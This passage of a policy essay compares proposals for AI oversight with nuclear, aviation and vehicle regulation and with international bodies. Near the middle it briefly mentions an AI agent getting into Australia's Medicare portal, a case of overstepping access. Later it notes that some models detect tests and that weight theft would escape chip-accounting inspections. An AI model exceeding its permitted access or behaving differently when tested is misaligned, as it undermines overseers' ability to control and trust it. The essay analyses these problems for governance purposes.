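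A software recall is cheap and reaches customers quickly, so acting after release is more attractive than it was for mechanical faults. Collecting enough evidence to demand a remedy was the slow part of the Tesla case, and that work takes staff. In 2025 government-wide cuts reduced NHTSA's workforce from 772 to about 555, and those who left included specialists in automated driving. The inspector general had already found in 2023 that the agency was missing its own deadlines for defect investigations.

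### Cars without steering wheels

Regulators wrote older standards for cars with drivers, so a car without manual controls may need an exemption. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Tesla certified its Cybercab without an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit on 3 September, the day the cars began commercial service in Austin. The audit covers about 1,000 vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, and the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to them.

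*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, though Zoox had also certified its own vehicle in 2022 and faced an investigation. The contrast shows that a company has an awkward incentive to launch first if it doubts it will get an exemption quickly. Tesla received extra time, until 30 October, to answer the agency, and in November it extended the service to Dallas. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), the audit had produced no public result by early December.

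NHTSA has proposed changes to six standards for cars without manual controls, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, promised final versions soon. Engineers are also developing the first federal test of how well an automated car drives, using movable dummy cars and pedestrians to imitate complicated traffic. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration wanted requirements for how these cars behave, years after companies began running driverless taxis in American cities. That month the Transportation Department also urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing ambulances and fire engines, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

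A lighter approach can also delay safety rules, though critics of slow regulators rarely cite such delays as examples. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives carmakers more time to fit a system that the agency expected in 2024 to save at least 360 lives a year. Many carmakers will fit good systems anyway, so the delay will probably lead to fewer deaths than that figure suggests.

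### Could NHTSA have tested first?

Requiring proof of safety before release would have been difficult. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for drug trials, a fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Companies had to put cars on public roads to learn how safe they were.

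California has compromised by issuing permits for driverless cars in stages. A company starts with a safety driver, then applies to remove the driver and later to charge for rides. The state can stop it at any stage. This approach suits products that do limited damage when they fail, because officials can learn from a few crashes before thousands of cars are on the road. It would also suit many AI products, such as tutoring software. It works much less well for a frontier model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, because a regulator cannot wait for several catastrophes to learn how often they happen.

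### Licensing a reactor

Nuclear regulators have always tried to prevent the first accident. A company can apply to the NRC for a construction permit and later an operating licence or, since 1989, for a single licence that combines the two. The agency's staff review the design, the site and the environmental effects, and the company pays for their time by the hour. An independent committee of experts advises on safety, and opponents can contest the application at a hearing.

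Critics point to how few reactors have begun operating under the 1989 process. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank that favours lighter regulation, counts only two in nearly 40 years, both new units at Vogtle in Georgia. The figure leaves out reactors that started up under older permits, but it is still remarkably low for a large country.

Regulation did make nuclear plants more expensive. In the 1970s and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, so companies had to redesign and rebuild parts of them. But utilities had begun cancelling orders several years before the accident, because electricity demand grew much more slowly after 1973 and they needed fewer new plants.

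Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of construction data from American nuclear plants. "Soft" costs, such as supervising labour, caused more than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were as little as one-thirteenth as productive as the industry expected. Some of the extra supervision was itself a response to regulation, so these figures do not isolate how much of the increase the NRC caused.

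Interest makes it even harder to assign blame. Suppose a utility spends the same amount at the end of each year and pays interest at rate r until the reactor opens after T years. The final bill is its spending multiplied by

((1 + r)ᵀ − 1) / (rT).

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build | Increase caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.33 | 17% |
| 12% | 1.35 | 2.01 | 49% |

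The same six-year delay does almost three times as much damage at the higher interest rate, which is closer to what utilities faced around 1980. Blame for the damage therefore falls partly on the regulator, for the delay, and partly on the central bank, for the interest rate. Contractors' mistakes also caused delays, and some utilities slowed construction because they did not yet need the power.

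Recent projects provide clearer evidence of causes other than licensing. The NRC licensed the new Vogtle units in 2012 after a review of nearly four years, when they were expected to cost about $14 billion. They opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, after their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. A South Carolina utility abandoned two similar reactors after spending about $9 billion. The NRC did contribute to the problems by requiring protection against aircraft impact, which forced design changes. In 2023 it certified a small reactor from NuScale, but the reactor's first customers cancelled their project that year because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up.

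The evidence suggests that licensing made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially when requirements changed during construction. It probably would not have stopped the industry without falling demand, high interest rates and poor construction management.

### What the NRC had no reason to count

The NRC's job was to protect the public from reactors, and the harm from plants that burned coal in their place was nobody's concern at the agency. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.03. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If coal supplied that electricity during a year's delay, the cost would be about

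7.9 × 25 ≈ 200 deaths,

and if gas supplied it, about 24. These are averages from mostly European data, and a modern American coal plant with good filters would do less harm. Even so, a reviewer who takes an extra year over a small risk may cost more lives than the review saves.

The NRC's hourly fees added to the problem, since the applicant paid for a long review and the agency lost nothing. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut fees for advanced reactor developers and told the NRC to revise its mission statement. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, keeps safety and adds the agency's role in making nuclear technology possible.

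Trump went much further in May 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes an order that set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing reactors running. It also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules. Fixed caps on the NRC's hourly fees enforce the review deadlines, according to Power Magazine, so a late review costs the agency money.

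### Results since the order

After a year, the NRC (2026) reported that it had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, for TerraPower's plant in Wyoming. It had approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed the licences of 18 reactors, one of them in under 12 months. It had also finished Part 53, a licensing route for any type of reactor, almost two years before Congress's deadline. Previously, developers of unusual designs had to request exemptions from rules written for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

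These results cannot be credited entirely to the order, because TerraPower had applied 14 months before Trump signed it and the Palisades review was also under way. The agency has had more trouble meeting the deadline for new rules. It usually handles three to six rule-makings a year but was working on 33 at once, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). In May its chairman, Ho Nieh, warned that some would be late. On 22 October, a month before the deadline, the agency finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order. The change lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

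The faster system also has less outside scrutiny. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules. In November 2026 the NRC limited its independent safety committee to new or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This limit is sensible if officials can identify those questions in advance. The FAA also meant to focus on such questions when it delegated work to Boeing, but it misjudged MCAS.

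Permits show that the agency is working faster, but companies still have to finance and build the reactors. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) cautions that policies have to last long enough for investors to recover their money, which an executive order cannot guarantee. No reactor licensed under Part 53 has started up, and serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a decline in review quality could go unnoticed for decades.

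A legislature that creates an AI regulator could require it from the start to weigh the harm caused by delay, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require of private verifiers. It is not yet clear from the NRC's experience how much such wording achieves, because the agency's new mission statement took effect within months of the deadlines, the fee caps and the White House pressure.

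## Proposals for an international AI agency

National AI regulators have the same limitation as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse to license a reactor in Wyoming but has no authority over one in Iran. AI also crosses borders far more easily than a reactor does. The AI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 belonged to an American company. Proposals for a world AI body mostly copy one of four existing organisations.

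| Model | What the original does | What an AI version would do | What states would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Inspect data centres and large training runs | Foreign inspectors at their most valuable sites |
| Standards | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards that states enforce | Write safety standards and audit national regulators | A law and a regulator that meet the standards |
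| Scientific assessment | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research | Report regularly on AI's abilities and risks | Very little |
| Joint research | CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva for its member states | Develop safety methods or frontier models in a shared laboratory | Large payments, and perhaps limits on private laboratories |

Governments have so far created only one of the four proposed bodies, a UN body for scientific assessment, which is the easiest to accept.

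### From OpenAI's call to the proposals of 2026

OpenAI made the inspection model famous in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but would leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea the following month, but pointed out that only member states could create one.

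*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al.), published in the summer of 2023, proposed separate bodies to assess the science, set standards, share access to AI with poorer countries, and conduct safety research. Ho and colleagues cautioned that the safety research body, modelled on CERN, might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention, and that those companies might refuse to share the models.

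Trager and colleagues (2023) developed the standards model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their laws and regulators met a minimum standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them AI chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and from May 2021 to September 2023 it stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States because Mexico's regulator did not meet them. This gave Mexico a strong reason to improve its regulator without ICAO needing any power to punish it.

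More recent proposals vary widely in ambition. In 2025 Demis Hassabis suggested combining a body modelled on CERN for research, one modelled on the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a UN-like body to decide how to use the technology. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European-led CERN for AI in January 2025. The think tank had earlier estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, several times CERN's own budget.

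MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would go furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a milder framework, with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one, including one on common methods for evaluating frontier models.

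On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Tools were a sensible place to start, because governments are unlikely to accept a limit if they cannot check whether their rivals are complying. The signatories know better than most people how fast the work is going, but they cannot commit their employers to anything.

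### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered an international agency and decided against proposing one for the time being. It thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew. It instead recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

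The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and write an annual report and shorter briefs. They may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. They review existing research and have no right to test models. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, have given money or in-kind support, but the panel does not state the amounts.

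The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, about three months after it first met. According to the UN's summary, the central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards have failed to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report describes an evidence dilemma much like Collingridge's, in which proof of a danger may come too late to act on. The panel's mandate did not allow it to advise governments to act, but Guterres told them, "Do not wait," according to UN News (2026).

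Three months is very fast compared with the climate panel's latest full assessment, which took about eight years, but it is still slow for AI. The AI panel's report cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. In November the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The AI panel plans thematic briefs between its annual reports, which should help, but it also depends on what companies disclose.

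The panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN University staff who helped draft its report answer to the panel on the content. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Any UN member could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its main output was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement: AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. None commits a government to a specific rule for frontier developers.

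The lack of detail is partly a result of inviting everyone. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. Tabassi and colleagues report that it is also the last session the General Assembly has authorised so far, although the panel's term runs until 2029.

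### A network of testing institutes

National testing institutes cooperate in more technical detail, but among far fewer countries. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the launch for research on AI-generated content.

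The institutes have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model, including tests of AI agents in several languages in 2025. Any treaty would need this work, because two governments cannot enforce a common safety limit if their tests produce different results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain's institute coordinates.

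The network has no inspectors and no legal right to examine a model, so it depends on the access each member can get in its own country. The White House's September request about the British institute showed that this access is fragile.

### China's organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article does not mention inspections, binding standards or a budget.

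Tabassi and colleagues report that experts at a private discussion in July called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. The experts noted that no Western country had joined and said that few African ones had. The second point looks wrong, since *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African founding members, more than a third of the total. Those governments may want what China is offering. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI, and Chinese open-weight models already provide some of that help.

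### The American refusal and what others want

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. A month later, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that good outcomes depended on independent, sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach", the Star Tribune reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

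That objection is weak as a description of the panel, because a body barred from recommending policies has little power to control AI. It is stronger as a prediction of what the panel might lead to. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. A government that opposes any AI treaty therefore has some reason to resist a body that might build the case for one.

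American officials still support some international arrangements. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. By July 2026 the administration's Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories. American officials also attended the Geneva Dialogue, where they stressed adoption and economic growth. The administration seems to object mainly to universal bodies in which the United States has one vote among 193, which also fits its support for the Carolina Principles.

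China says the UN should have a central role and voted for the panel, but is also building an organisation of its own. The EU wants an independent scientific baseline and warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. Developing countries mostly want computing power, skills and a say in decisions. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first in the Dialogue's consultations, while most other groups put safety first. A future agency that offered poorer countries only restrictions would therefore struggle to win their votes.

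### What the atomic agency could and could not find

The IAEA opened in 1957, and its inspections expanded after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must declare its nuclear material and let the agency check the declaration. The agency spends more than €400 million a year from its regular budget, and inspection takes the largest share.

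Inspectors treat a nuclear plant a bit like a bank. For each period they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure samples, seal containers and install cameras to check that a nuclear plant's records are accurate. The agency regards 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and measurement errors in a large plant can hide that much. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors use cameras and seals partly because measurements alone are not precise enough.

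A worse weakness emerged in Iraq, where the agency's inspectors checked whether the country's declaration was correct but had little power to find out whether it was complete. They had regularly inspected the material Iraq declared and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, the same complex the agency had been visiting.

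The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take dust samples to check for undeclared work. More than 140 states now apply it, but joining is voluntary.

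Inspectors can detect a violation that nobody then stops, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could report the breach to the UN Security Council, but it had no means of its own to stop the programme.

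The agency's record in Iran is more mixed. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits and unusually intrusive monitoring, and the agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The agency knew the size of that stockpile because its inspectors still had access. After Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites that month, Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors lost track of the material.

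President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb explain part of the difference, but inspections also helped governments trust that their neighbours weren't building one.

### Could inspectors monitor AI?

The most ambitious AI projects, like nuclear weapons programs, need rare equipment. The UN panel reports that a single company has at least 80 percent of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced chips. These companies include ASML, which makes the lithography machines; TSMC, which makes the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. An agency could record each chip as it left the factory and ask owners to account for it later.

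Large training runs are also hard to hide. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 320 chips, which fit in one room. Better methods reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous system. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a run that required 32,000 chips would require about 400 after four years. Inspectors would then have to monitor a very large number of ordinary buildings, or accept that their system would delay dangerous systems by only a few years.

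Locating the chips isn't enough, since the same data centre can train a frontier model or serve customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check how chips are being used.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and test whether their records match the log.
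4. The agency tracks chip sales, so that a developer cannot do the forbidden run on undeclared hardware.

This would make a large secret training run much riskier for the developer, but governments would have to agree on the system and engineers would have to secure the chips against tampering. It would also reveal little about what a model can do. Inspectors can measure the mass of plutonium, which has the same properties in every laboratory, but a model has no equivalent quantity. Tests are an imperfect substitute because some models can detect them. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each problem. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's method of accounting for missing material would not detect the theft.

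The biggest difference is political. The non-proliferation treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, and the great powers supported it because it let them keep their own. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. An AI treaty that exempted both countries would therefore leave about 90 percent of that computing power uninspected.

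The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles is a better nuclear precedent. Each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory for 13 years. Rivals can evidently accept inspectors at sensitive sites when each wants the other to stop. But both governments owned the missiles and could count them. Most frontier models are built by private companies, which fear losing their secrets to competitors as well as spies.

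American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May and November 2026 without agreeing on anything of this kind. Tabassi and colleagues describe a discussion whose participants thought smaller deals were more realistic, such as a shared response to accidents with open-weight models, or reports of AI risks in the financial system. These deals would need little inspection because both countries would want the warnings.

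### Sovereignty and concentration of power

Kratsios's argument about sovereignty is popular well outside the United States. China also appeals to sovereignty, by which it means state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. Governments do not want foreign officials deciding which models their companies may train, and voters could not remove those officials if they decided badly.

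Supporters can reply that most countries have little sovereignty over AI to lose, because they rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. Foreign customers had no say when Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos and Fable, and many Pax Silica members have since sought assurances that they will keep their access to American models. These countries would gain from an agency that gave every member a seat. This reply doesn't persuade the United States or China, which would be giving up real control. They would give up less under the standards model than under inspection, because each country would write its own law and run its own regulator, and could still leave if the standards became unacceptable.

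Critics also fear that a world agency would concentrate power. An inspectorate with access to every frontier laboratory would be a prime target for spies, and a single joint laboratory might end up with the only models of their kind, leaving whoever controlled it without a competitor. A cap on training would also protect whoever was ahead when it took effect, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which many governments have long resented.

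Supporters of an international agency usually answer that power over AI is already highly concentrated in a few companies that no voter chose. The private sector produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025, according to the panel. That concentration is a good reason for oversight, but it doesn't show that a world body would use its power any better. The agency's design matters more. Its inspectors would not need to own models or run a laboratory, and they could report breaches to member governments without the power to impose penalties, much as the IAEA does.

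The atomic treaty also offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting its restrictions. An AI treaty could promise access to models and computing power, which developing countries asked for in Geneva. But some of this help would spread the abilities that the agency was trying to contain. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.
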